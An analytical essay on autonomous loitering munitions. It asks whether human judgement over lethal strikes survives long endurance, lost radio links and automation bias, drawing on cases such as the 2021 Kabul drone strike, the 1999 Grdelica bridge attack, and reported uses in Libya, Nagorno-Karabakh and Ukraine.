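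The link between intention and consequence depends less directly on distance in space and time. If only one vehicle in the street matches the target description, the soldier has in effect chosen it. If five match, the weapon determines which driver dies, even if the whole event lasts ten seconds. A longer search over a larger area usually puts more matching vehicles within reach, so distance tends to weaken the link, but a crowded street can weaken it just as quickly.

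Restraint depends on whether a person sees the target before the last chance to hold back. A soldier watching a street can notice that a fighter is exhausted and decide not to launch, but there may be no time to reconsider after launch. If a wall hides the street from the soldier, nobody has the chance to show mercy, and adding six hours to the flight would not change that. The soldier is also left with most of the other uncertainty that a view of the street would remove. A recent drone image would help far more with a ten-second flight than with a six-hour one.

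Distance is therefore one common cause of ignorance about the particular target, and it makes that ignorance harder to correct.

Some critics object to autonomous strikes on people even when there is no such ignorance. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a UN meeting in 2016 that letting machines determine when and where to use force against humans would "reduce those humans to objects". Boulanin and colleagues note that a strict version of this view would require a person to reason about every use of force. That would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that intercept uninhabited military targets such as missiles. Someone who holds this view would object to a ten-second flight as much as to a nine-hour one.

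### The artillery objection

One objection is that artillery crews have long fired at targets they could not see. If this is compatible with human judgement, launching a loitering munition seems to be as well.

Boulanin and colleagues reply that the user of a non-autonomous weapon chooses the specific target and the time and place of the strike, although the confusion of war may still upset the plan. With an autonomous weapon, according to the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, "it is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user".

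Gunners who have chosen a point of impact can look up the coordinates, find out what building stands there and learn whether a family lives next door. They can then refuse to fire because of what they have learned about that place. The crew of a Harpy in autonomous mode can ask the same questions about a whole search area, but they cannot concentrate on the spot the weapon will strike, because a radar operator has yet to reveal it.

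This reply establishes a real difference, though it does not show that gunners always know more. Gunners know the place better, but when they shell a wood at night they may have no idea who is in it. The Harpy's crew may know more about the kind of object they will hit, because they can expect it to be transmitting like an enemy radar.

Land mines do little to support the objection, though they are a closer precedent because a victim sets off the mine long after the person who laid it has left. Bode and Watts cite them as an obvious example of diminished human control, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. Also, unlike the crew of a searching munition, the person who lays a mine chooses where it will explode.

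The reply does not apply to a weapon like the Harop when its operator picks the target. Extending the case to such weapons requires a further argument about the quality of the operator's approval.

### How practice may lower the standard

Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting on mobile weapons with growing range and endurance potentially makes human control over specific strikes "more nominal than meaningful". By the time an operator has to approve a strike, the situation may have changed since launch, and under pressure they may not grasp how. A person can therefore approve every strike and still exercise very little judgement. This reflects a principle in both of the 2016 papers, that a person who presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise real control.

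Critics' larger worry is what happens when armed forces get used to weaker human control. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) describes social norms as understandings of what is appropriate, often implicit and seldom discussed in public. States can agree in a diplomatic text that humans must keep control over force without saying how much control is enough. Meanwhile, their armed forces buy and use weapons that leave the operator a little less to do, and this practice comes to define what "enough" means. Bode concludes that the current norm appears to accept a reduced form of control as "appropriate". In her account, this norm built up over decades of separate decisions about design and use, and she doesn't claim that anyone planned it.

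Bode's earliest evidence comes from air defence. In the 1960s, developers feared that human operators would react too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so they gave more of the work to machines. By the late 1970s, ships had systems such as the American Phalanx that could track and engage targets automatically. On the French Crotale, the operator had only a limited time to override the software. Bode argues that operators became supervisors who had little to do until they suddenly had seconds to decide. In her view, such problems contributed to air defences shooting down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft.

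This history supports the claim that militaries can come to accept a smaller human role, but it is weak evidence that distance is the cause. The operators of a ship's guns are close to the weapon, and they struggle because events move too fast. Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions reduce the human role further because they move around, can attack a wider range of targets and are used in populated areas. They may be right, but these differences make loitering munitions a new source of pressure on the norm rather than a continuation of the earlier one.

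Bode and Watts acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of how much judgement operators exercise now, and there is also little of how much they exercised before. What users consider acceptable cannot be inferred from a weapon's capabilities. STM's insistence that an operator controls the Kargu-2 suggests that the company still thought the public expected human control. Bode and Watts urge states to affirm and strengthen the current standard of direct human assessment, so they do not think it has disappeared.

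People who argue that distance weakens human judgement fear that states will keep requiring human approval while operators exercise less judgement in giving it. To tell whether this is happening, researchers would need records of how long operators spend on each decision, what information they have when they make it, and how often they reject a target that the software proposes.

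## The case that judgement survives distance or gains from it

Defenders of long-endurance weapons have two main answers to this worry. The time-to-decide argument is that a munition that can circle gives its operator longer to study a target and more chances to decide against attacking it. The advance-judgement argument is that people can exercise judgement before launch, when they choose what the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and under what conditions it must stop. The two arguments depend on different facts, so each needs its own test.

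### Time to watch, wait and refuse

Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel argued in *Loitering Munitions* (2017), the Center for the Study of the Drone's survey of weapons then in use or development, that loitering gives the person choosing the target "time to decide when and what to strike". The user can track a possible target for a long time, which could make it easier to tell combatants from civilians than with a mortar, a rocket or a small missile. On several models, the user can also call off an attack and ditch the aircraft harmlessly.

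Suppose a mortar crew and the operator of a loitering munition are both told of a machine gun in a farmyard. If a child walks into the yard after the mortar crew has fired, the crew cannot stop the shell. The munition's operator can see the child on the video and keep the munition circling until she has gone, or call off the attack. Longer endurance lets the operator wait longer, so on this view the hours in the air that worry Bode and Watts help to protect civilians.

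AeroVironment says that operators of its Switchblade 300 must approve each strike and can wave it off, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, given to the UK Parliament in 2023. Gettinger and Michel report that the US Army wanted a wave-off feature on a small munition it was seeking for its soldiers. The request shows that the Army valued the option, but not how often operators use it in combat.

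The comparison with a mortar somewhat overstates the munition's advantage. A mortar crew can also wait before firing, and a small reconnaissance drone can show the crew the same farmyard. The munition's advantage is that its operator can still change its course near the end, when a mortar shell would already be falling.

Some munitions allow very little waiting. Gettinger and Michel list the Switchblade with an endurance of 0.2 hours (12 minutes) and a range of 5 kilometres. Assuming a speed of 100 kilometres per hour, it would take three minutes to reach a target at that range, which leaves nine minutes for watching. An operator who has seen nothing convincing by the eleventh minute must either accept a doubtful target or waste the weapon, which costs about $70,000 according to Gettinger and Michel. A munition that could land and be reused would remove much of the pressure to strike.

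The difficulty with very long flights is boredom. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) compares supervising a slow autonomous system to watching grass grow, and expects the supervisor's attention to fade. Six hours of endurance may therefore give an operator much less than six hours of careful observation.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul had the kind of time that the time-to-decide argument relies on. They watched a car by drone for about eight hours before a commander approved a strike on it, which killed ten civilians.

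General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, described the day at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Three days earlier, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8.52 in the morning, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that US analysts linked to ISIS-K, and drones began following it. In the afternoon, analysts watched several men load the boot and took the items for explosives. At 4.51 the driver reversed into another compound, about three kilometres from the airport. A Hellfire missile hit the car at 4.53.

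General Chris Donahue, the ground force commander at the airport, approved the launch, according to Janes. The driver was an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his conclusions about the civilian casualties (CIVCAS). He found that the car had posed no risk to US forces. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

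In his example of this bias, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, analysts became suspicious when they saw someone hand over a computer bag at the suspected ISIS-K location, because the attackers of 26 August had used one. According to military documents described in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone*, analysts also judged a package to be explosives from its size and how carefully someone handled it. Longer surveillance gave the team more ordinary behaviour to misread.

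The team also spent most of those hours on the car and the places it had visited earlier, and had only two minutes to study the yard with the car in it. They chose that moment to strike because the car had stopped, which they believed would reduce the danger to civilians, and they were convinced there were none in the area. They had seen one man approach the car, but took him for a co-conspirator. Said's later study of the video found evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before launch. The drone crews could pass on what they noticed only through a secure chat service.

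McKenzie said both that this "was not a rushed strike" and that his forces lacked "the luxury of time" to develop a pattern of life, a picture of people's daily routines. These statements can both be true, because eight hours may be plenty of time to notice a child in a yard, but it may take days to learn that a man who carries bags and containers between buildings works for a charity. Even a munition that can circle for nine hours could not watch for that long. Endurance is therefore better suited to checking who is near a target than to finding out who the target is. The team in Kabul was wrong about both.

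The case shows that time, a working video link and human approval do not guarantee a sound decision. It does not show that less time would have been better, since a strike at nine in the morning would have rested on the same false lead. It is also a single strike, investigated because it went wrong. To measure the value of waiting, researchers would also need to know how often crews watched for hours and then held fire. Said repeatedly warned reporters against extrapolating from a "very unique" strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says his account raises profound questions about the methods of the whole programme.

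The Kabul strike also had the support of a large team with several reusable drones, whereas the operator of a backpack munition may have one camera and a few minutes. That operator has less information to misread but also fewer people to point out a mistake. Time helps most when someone uses it to look for reasons not to strike. Said recommended better sharing of information, a better check for civilians and procedures to counter confirmation bias.

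### Judgement before launch

The advance-judgement argument is that the best time to think about a strike may be well before it. A planner with two days, a lawyer and a map can consider questions that an operator with 20 seconds cannot. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) uses an archer to illustrate how a decision can govern what happens later. A skilled archer waits for a lull in the wind before shooting, but cannot control the arrow once it has left the bow. The archer could not control an arrow with automatic stabilisers after release either, but it would still follow the archer's intention.

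Devitt accepts that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and on what might change in that time. Suppose a child walks into the targeted building after launch. If the projectile could detect the child and abort under a stopping condition set beforehand, it would prevent the harm without a new human order.

In a 2023 chapter, Devitt develops this idea into a proposal for advance control directives, documents in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact with people. They are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

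Before signing such a directive, commanders would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records for review. For a munition like the Harpy, a directive might permit attacks on specified radar signals within a marked area until two o'clock, and require the weapon to break off if it lost satellite navigation.

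The signature alone would mean little. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information, chosen to suit someone's agenda, cannot bear moral responsibility for what follows. The commander must also understand how the system reaches its conclusions and when to distrust them. Software may identify an enemy truck with 95% confidence, but fog or a cardboard decoy can make that figure meaningless.

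Devitt argues only that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification and open it to scrutiny, not that directives would make any particular weapon acceptable. The chapter's less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. In the torpedo example, someone seems to have chosen the ship already, so the target is much less uncertain than it is for a munition searching for any matching object.

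Devitt also raises an objection drawn from the medical model. There is plenty of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients cannot foresee the choices they will face. Devitt thinks military planners should take this seriously, but replies that engineers can limit a machine to functions people can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

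This reply leaves out the important role of doctors and relatives, who read a patient's directive at the bedside and can consider what the patient would have wanted in a situation nobody foresaw. No one does this for a munition that is out of contact. The cases also differ because patients decide mainly about their own treatment, whereas a commander decides about other people's lives.

Planners would not think to include some of the hardest cases. Devitt's 2021 chapter retells Scharre's story of a girl herding goats in Afghanistan who circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not need a rule about sparing children to decide against targeting her. An autonomous weapon might lawfully have targeted her, although a planner could write such a rule for it.

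### The US position on existing law

The US government has used a version of the advance-judgement argument. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) that American officials avoided the word "control" because it might imply that a person has to keep directing the weapon. The directive relies heavily on design, testing and training. If a weapon cannot complete an attack as its operators intended, including within the intended time and area, it should stop or seek further human input.

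At UN expert meetings, the US delegation argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike the weapon recommends exercises little or no judgement. Roff and Moyes used a similar example to argue that someone must judge each attack. The US delegation, however, said that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation" and concluded that people can exercise some of it when they design and set up the weapon.

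In these debates, US officials held that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient to govern autonomous weapons, according to Watts's summary of their statements up to early 2023. They asked other states not to stigmatise autonomy, said that the legality of a weapon's use depends on its operational context, and argued that autonomy could reduce civilian harm and help carry out a commander's intent. With Britain and other partners, they proposed "principles and good practices". The president's order of June 2026 to update the directive may since have changed the details of US policy.

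The US position is that existing law applies to attacks with these weapons and is enough to govern them. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but Bode and Watts, like the ICRC, dispute the second and want new binding rules. Bode and Watts also want states to preserve direct human assessment of each strike, which an advance directive could not provide.

Said found no violation of the law of war in the Kabul strike, though he was an Air Force officer investigating his own country's forces, and others may read the evidence differently. If he was right, a strike can be lawful and still rest on a badly mistaken judgement. The claim that existing law suffices therefore does not settle how much a commander should know before launching a weapon that will choose its own target.

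American officers have sometimes been unwilling to rely on advance judgement. In the 1990s, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA worked on LOCAAS, a small autonomous loitering munition for hunting mobile missile launchers. According to Gettinger and Michel, the programme ended in the early 2000s after the Air Force decided that the lack of human oversight was too great a risk. Better sensors might change that assessment today, but the officers wanted more oversight even though the launchers were military targets.

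### Radars at sea and trucks in a town

An advance judgement is only as good as the facts behind it. Before launching a weapon that will attack without human approval, a commander needs good reason to believe that:

- everything in the search area that matches the target profile is a lawful target;
- this will stay true until the weapon strikes or its time runs out;
- a strike on any matching object would not cause excessive harm to civilians nearby;
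- the attack will still serve its purpose when it happens;
- the weapon can detect the foreseeable ways in which these assumptions might fail, and will then stop.

A commander might launch an anti-radar munition over a stretch of sea that a patrol aircraft has just found empty of civilian ships. Its target profile covers only signals from the enemy's air-defence radars, and can exclude merchant ships' navigation radars if their signals are different enough. Ships move slowly compared with aircraft, so the commander can estimate how soon one might enter the area and set the weapon to stop searching before then. No civilians live near the target. A neutral warship may still arrive with a similar radar, an enemy crew may surrender with its radar still on, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. But these possibilities are few enough to consider beforehand, and a short time limit makes each of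 them less likely.

A munition that searches for military trucks in a town is much harder to justify in this way. Trucks that look alike may carry different loads, the commander's knowledge of the streets goes out of date within minutes, and the expected harm from a strike depends on exactly where the truck is parked. So even a perfect match to the profile would leave most of the legal and moral questions unanswered.

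These examples differ in both the target and the surroundings, and either can undermine a judgement made in advance. A radar on the roof of a block of flats may be clearly military, but the commander still needs to know who is in the building. Striking a lone truck in a desert would endanger no one nearby, but its driver may be a civilian trader.

Stopping conditions are also more reliable at sea than in a town. A weapon can keep to a time limit with a clock, and to a boundary with an accurate position. To stop when civilians are nearby, it has to recognise them, which trained people watching live video failed to do in Kabul. A weapon is also more likely to need that last condition in a town.

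The intelligence in Kabul would have made a poor target profile. It described a white Toyota Corolla, and Said concluded that the team had wrongly connected the intelligence to a specific house and car. A weapon programmed to attack white Corollas leaving a suspect compound could have made the same connection with no one to question it.

### The role of the radio link

The time-to-decide argument holds only if a link can carry video to the operator and orders back to the munition in wartime. The link must work until the operator approves the target, and until moments before impact to allow a wave-off. If jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot use the munition's remaining endurance to decide, even if it has five hours left.

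The advance-judgement argument does not depend on a communications link after launch, and Devitt's directives are meant for periods when people cannot intervene. Evidence of jamming therefore does not weaken the argument, unless the jamming also disrupts the weapon's navigation. But proof that recognition software often confuses farm trucks with military ones would seriously weaken the case for sending an autonomous munition into a town. It would matter much less for an operator who studies each truck on clear video and does not rely on the software to identify it.

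In Kabul, the link worked well enough for people to follow the car all day. The strike is strong evidence of how people can misuse time, but weak evidence about the judgement of a commander who spends two days planning an attack on radars at sea. Planners can also suffer from confirmation bias, but they have more opportunity to ask an outsider to check their assumptions.

The maker of a munition that offers both human approval and an autonomous mode may need both arguments to defend a single flight. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own software, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, its software alone may not justify a strike, and it may have to withdraw. A munition set to withdraw when it loses its link never strikes without its operator. If it is set to keep searching, the maker can no longer defend it by pointing to the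 operator, and the commander must have known enough at launch to justify whatever it strikes after the link is lost.

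## Whether a person can still decide after launch

An operator needs four things at the same moment to approve or call off a strike: a working two-way radio link, a picture clear enough to judge the target, time to act, and attention to spare. A clear picture is no use if it arrives half a second before impact or while the operator is watching another aircraft.

Data links to the operator are most likely to fail near the end of the flight. The camera gives its best view of the target from close up, but by then the munition may be within reach of enemy jammers and only seconds from impact.

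### How jamming breaks the link

The link carries video to the operator and orders to the munition. An operator who loses only the video can still give orders but cannot see the target area. If only the orders fail to get through, the operator may see a civilian approach the target but be unable to intervene.

Jammers transmit noise on the frequencies that a receiver uses, so that it can't pick out the signal it needs. A radio signal that spreads freely weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the munition, a jammer stands beside the target, and both transmit with the same power in all directions. When the munition is 1 kilometre from the target, the jammer's signal reaches it (10 ÷ 1)² = 100 times as strongly as the operator's. At 500 metres the ratio is 400. The operator's own receiver is roughly as far from the jammer as from the munition, so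 the video may suffer much less. The operator could therefore still receive video from a munition but no longer be able to send it commands.

Jamming makes autonomy attractive but not inevitable, because engineers can make links harder to jam. They can spread the signal over many frequencies, concentrate it in one direction or relay it. Colonel Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic-warfare chief, said in 2026 that Russian long-range attacks include loitering munitions whose radios form a mesh network, according to Janes. In such a network, each aircraft can pass on signals for the others. Russian and Ukrainian forces also fly short-range drones connected by an optical fibre that unreels behind them and is immune to radio jamming. A fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, and the enemy can shoot down a relay, but both methods keep a person connected.

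### What the weapon does next

When the link fails, the munition follows an instruction that its designers or crew set beforehand. The possible instructions differ in how much human judgement they preserve.

| Response to a lost link | What remains of human judgement | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Break off and circle until the link returns | No strike without a new order | The munition may run out of endurance first |
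| Fly back and land | No strike | The munition needs working navigation and a safe way to land |
| Ditch or self-destruct | No deliberate strike | Wreckage or a live warhead may fall on people |
| Complete an attack that a person has approved | The approval stands, but nobody can wave off the strike | A civilian may arrive after the link fails |
| Keep searching and attack whatever matches the target profile | Only the judgement made before launch | The software may choose the wrong object |

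An enemy is likely to put jammers around the targets most worth hitting, so a crew whose munitions always broke off the attack when the link failed might rarely destroy those targets. This is the main reason jamming encourages autonomy in the last stage of flight. The munition may have only a kilometre or so left to cover without orders, and software that follows an image can often guide it that far.

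The same camera and processor might also be able to search for a target. Wahid Nawabi, the head of AeroVironment, is quoted by Bode and Watts as saying that the technology for a "fully autonomous mission" with the Switchblade "pretty much exists today". This is the manufacturer's claim, and it doesn't show how well such a mission would go. Bode and Watts worry that, without binding rules, armed forces that have this capability but don't yet use it may eventually do so to gain an advantage.

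Abandoning a strike can also be dangerous. In March 2022, photographs of unexploded Russian KUB munitions in Kyiv appeared online. Bode and Watts infer that the munitions had either malfunctioned or been brought down by Ukrainian electronic warfare. Ukrainian officials said that another KUB, carrying a kilogram of explosives and metal balls, hit a tall building in the city's Podil district and set its roof on fire.

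### Following a target and choosing one

Makers use the word "autonomous" for two different abilities. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous", but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". WB Group advertises an autonomous attack mode for the Warmate that uses video to track targets someone has already selected. In both cases a person picks the target and the software keeps the munition pointed at it. The ICRC holds that locking on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon an autonomous weapon system.

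Suppose an operator approves a strike on a truck when the munition is 800 metres away, and jamming cuts the link at 700 metres. Nobody can now call off the attack, but a person has judged that particular truck seconds before impact. The operator is in much the same position as a gunner whose shell is in the air, but has the advantage of having just seen the target.

The distinction is less clear when the software loses its target. If the truck drives under some trees and a similar one comes out, a munition that locks on to the second truck has in effect chosen a target, even though the strike would be recorded as approved by a person. This is more likely when the last stretch is long or when similar vehicles are close together. Designers can reduce the risk by making the munition break off whenever it loses the image, but it will then miss more of the approved targets.

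Descriptions of a weapon may also leave out who chooses the target. The KUB's maker says the munition strikes coordinates that are "set manually or based on an image from a target guidance payload". Bode and Watts think the second option may mean loading images of a type of target for the munition to look for. They could not establish whether an operator would then check the object it found.

### Two air attacks in 1999

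On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. While the bomb was in the air, a passenger train moved onto the bridge, and the bomb hit the train. A committee that reviewed the attack for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reported at least ten deaths, while Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20 civilians killed.

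General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the pilot noticed the train "with less than a second to go" and could no longer divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the video NATO released, questioned its playback speed and argued that the crew had considerably longer. The committee considered his report and concluded that, even by his estimate, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

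A modern wave-off might or might not have saved the train. Elbit says that an operator can abort a SkyStriker strike up to two seconds before impact. That would not have been enough on Clark's account, though on Wenz's account an operator who recognised the train at once could have stopped the attack. But Clark also said that the pilot was concentrating on the aim point on a screen of about five inches. Someone watching the centre of the picture that closely may notice very late that something is entering from the edge.

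Even an attentive operator can do little in the last few seconds. If the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice a danger, decide and send an order, and the order has to arrive two seconds before impact, the operator can respond only to what is visible at least 3.5 seconds before impact. In that time, a child running at 5 metres per second covers 17.5 metres, and a car at 54 kilometres per hour covers about 52. Anyone hidden from the camera within those distances of the target could reach it too late for the operator to save them.

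The aircraft then attacked the bridge again. According to Clark, the pilot knew he had hit a train but believed he still had to complete his mission. He circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge. The train had slid forward after the first impact, smoke hid much of the scene, and the second bomb also struck part of the train. The second attack was a new decision, and the crew had more than a few seconds to make it. The committee's members disagreed about whether it involved recklessness but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the incident. Makers advertise the chance to abort and attack again as a safeguard, but at Grdelica a second chance to decide led to another strike on the train.

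Two days later, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing about 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. NATO said the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video, but like military vehicles to pilots looking down from about five kilometres. The crews had relied on eyesight, so the more accurate video did not help them in time. At about one o'clock, nearly two hours after the first bomb, commanders appear to have suspended the attacks until someone could verify the target. In a long operation, doubts about earlier strikes can still prevent later ones.

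### Trusting the software

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over one's own judgement, as one of the best-documented ways people leave more of a decision to a machine.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured this tendency in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They asked students to watch a set of gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. These students knew the aid was very reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When it recommended something the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

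In the earlier hypothetical example, a munition passing over 100 civilian vehicles, with a 1% chance of error on each, had a 63% chance of at least one false match. If an operator had to approve each strike, the chance of a wrong strike would be about 48% if the operator accepted 65% of false matches, and about 5% if the operator accepted only 5% of them. How much human approval reduces the risk therefore depends on how well the operator checks each match.

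Students in a laboratory are a poor substitute for soldiers, who have more training and know that someone may die. Soldiers also have a harder task in one respect, because they have no gauge that is always right and must compare the software's proposal with a moving and perhaps blurred picture. The experiment shows that people with access to the correct information may fail to use it once a machine has given them an answer, but it cannot be used to estimate an error rate for any real munition.

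### One operator and several aircraft

Automation can also improve judgement by taking over other tasks. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Audible alerts and an autopilot both reduced interference between these tasks, and pilots with the autopilot also searched for targets better. An operator who does not have to fly the munition can give more attention to what it is about to hit.

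That benefit shrinks if commanders use the time saved to give the operator more aircraft. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation of one person supervising 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirecting them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, participants did markedly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. They suggested that performance drops significantly once people are busy more than 70% of the time. The simulated missiles needed little attention between orders, so the results do not show that one person could safely approve strikes by 12 munitions.

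Suppose that each munition presents an object for approval every five minutes, and that the operator needs 30 seconds to study it. One munition then takes up 10% of the operator's time, and ten take up all of it. Requests would also arrive in clusters. If three arrived at once, the operator would not begin studying the last for a minute, and by then a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would have moved more than 800 metres.

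A package of ten munitions is realistic. Army Recognition (2025) reported that Poland had ordered 36 sets of the Warmate 3, each with one command element and ten munitions. The order shows only what WB Group delivers together, not whether one operator can fly all ten at once. A crew could launch them one after another. According to Defence Industry Europe's *WB Group secures framework agreement to deliver Warmate loitering systems*, people operate the Warmate in real time from its video.

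Other companies do make claims about simultaneous control. The Russian developer Kaysant says that one person can fly five Artemida-10 attack drones at once, according to www1.ru's *A swarm of five FPV drones per operator* (2026). Combat trials had not yet taken place in May 2026. Auterion, which makes drone software, says that one operator struck three targets in a live-fire test in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and the software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer has controlled up to 25 drones in tests, but a typical deployment uses three, with a crew of three people. These announcements address whether several drones can fly and strike together, but they omit the share of wrong targets that operators notice as the number of drones rises, which the claim to human control depends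 on.

*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, suggests giving a group of drones under one operator some ability to respond to threats automatically. This might save the operator work without the drones deciding what to attack.

Pavlenko also said that Russian forces struggle to attack a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at once. Russia may launch hundreds of drones together, he explained, but they arrive at different times after flying 200 kilometres. He did not attribute the difficulty to overloaded operators.

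### Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

The best-known allegation that a loitering munition attacked people without a human order comes from a single paragraph in a United Nations report of more than 500 pages. In Libya in March 2020, government forces pursued retreating fighters loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The UN panel of experts wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted the fighters down. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

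Bode and Watts point out that the panel never stated outright that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that it had flown in an autonomous mode. A munition programmed to attack without a data link might complete an attack on a target that a person had chosen, or it might look for a target itself. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests the second.

STM's advertising supports both readings. In a 2018 video, the company promised an attack by "entry of the target coordinates", which a person would supply. The video also appeared to show the software identifying a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then hit. After the UN report, STM said an operator carries out every strike, but Bode and Watts think the company probably changed its description rather than the weapon. There is good evidence that Kargu-2s were used in Libya, but their use without human approval remains unverified.

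The evidence from Nagorno-Karabakh has a similar gap. In April 2016, an Armenian defence ministry spokesman said that an Azerbaijani Harop had struck a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. Online footage appears to show a Harop in the area. The operator of a Harop has several chances to intervene, but the footage cannot show whether the operator recognised the bus or what they thought was in it.

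By the war of autumn 2020, Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. Analysts documented the destruction of Armenian tanks, artillery, radars and trucks from images, but these records generally do not identify the type of loitering munition used. Azerbaijan also reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the defenders switched on their radars, Harops attacked the radars. According to the analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, the Harop "picked up the radar signal" and flew into the target. An operator may have checked each radar on video first, or the signal alone may have guided the munition, as in an attack by a Harpy, and a recording of the explosion would look the same in both cases.

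### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more footage, and Bode and Watts examined the record up to January 2023. Russia's ZALA Aero says its Lancet-3 can find and strike a target autonomously. The munition also has a camera and a communications module that let an operator inspect the target before the strike. Published videos show that these weapons were used, and often what they hit, but whoever publishes them can leave out the failures. In several of the Lancet videos, soldiers run from the target seconds before impact. The scene an operator approved can therefore change when it is too late to stop the attack.

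In the most relevant 2025 account of human approval, Bode writes that, according to various reports, Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that release force without human approval in the terminal stage, although people usually do approve strikes by such weapons. Her sources for the Ukrainian practice are two articles by the journalist David Hambling, from 2023 and 2024. The wording could mean that the software was completing an attack on a vehicle that a person had already chosen, which jamming encourages and which would preserve human approval in the sense that matters here. It could also mean that the software was choosing the vehicle itself, which would make the munition an autonomous weapon system.

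*Poland confirms thousands of Warmate loitering munitions delivered to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that a representative of WB Group, which makes the Warmate, said the company had delivered thousands of them to Ukraine since 2014 and that they had repeatedly worked without satellite navigation. If so, a Warmate can find its way when an enemy jams satellite signals, but the operator's video and orders may still not get through, because they use a different link.

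This evidence makes it likely that some munitions in Ukraine finish their attacks without a working link. It is much weaker evidence that they routinely choose their own targets.

### Supervision in real time

In October 2025, the ICRC said that "almost all" autonomous weapon systems had an operator who supervised them in real time and could intervene. It also said that armed forces generally used these weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places where civilians were absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons were fixed in place.

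The ICRC gives no source for its statement about supervision, though it cites the 2015 paper by Scharre and Horowitz for the next sentence, on defensive weapons that shoot down incoming projectiles. The statement about supervision cannot apply to every weapon that fits the ICRC's definition, because the definition includes mines, which nobody supervises in real time. The ICRC itself treats mines as an exception to the restrained practice it describes.

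The statement is plausible as a summary of air-defence guns on ships and similar systems. Their operators are usually close by and may be able to use a cable, so link loss is less of a problem. It is a bigger problem for a loitering munition 40 kilometres away in heavy jamming, and the ICRC lists such "offensive" weapons among the developments that could erode existing limits. Supervision is also a weaker safeguard than approval, because a supervised weapon attacks if the operator does nothing, while one that needs approval does not.

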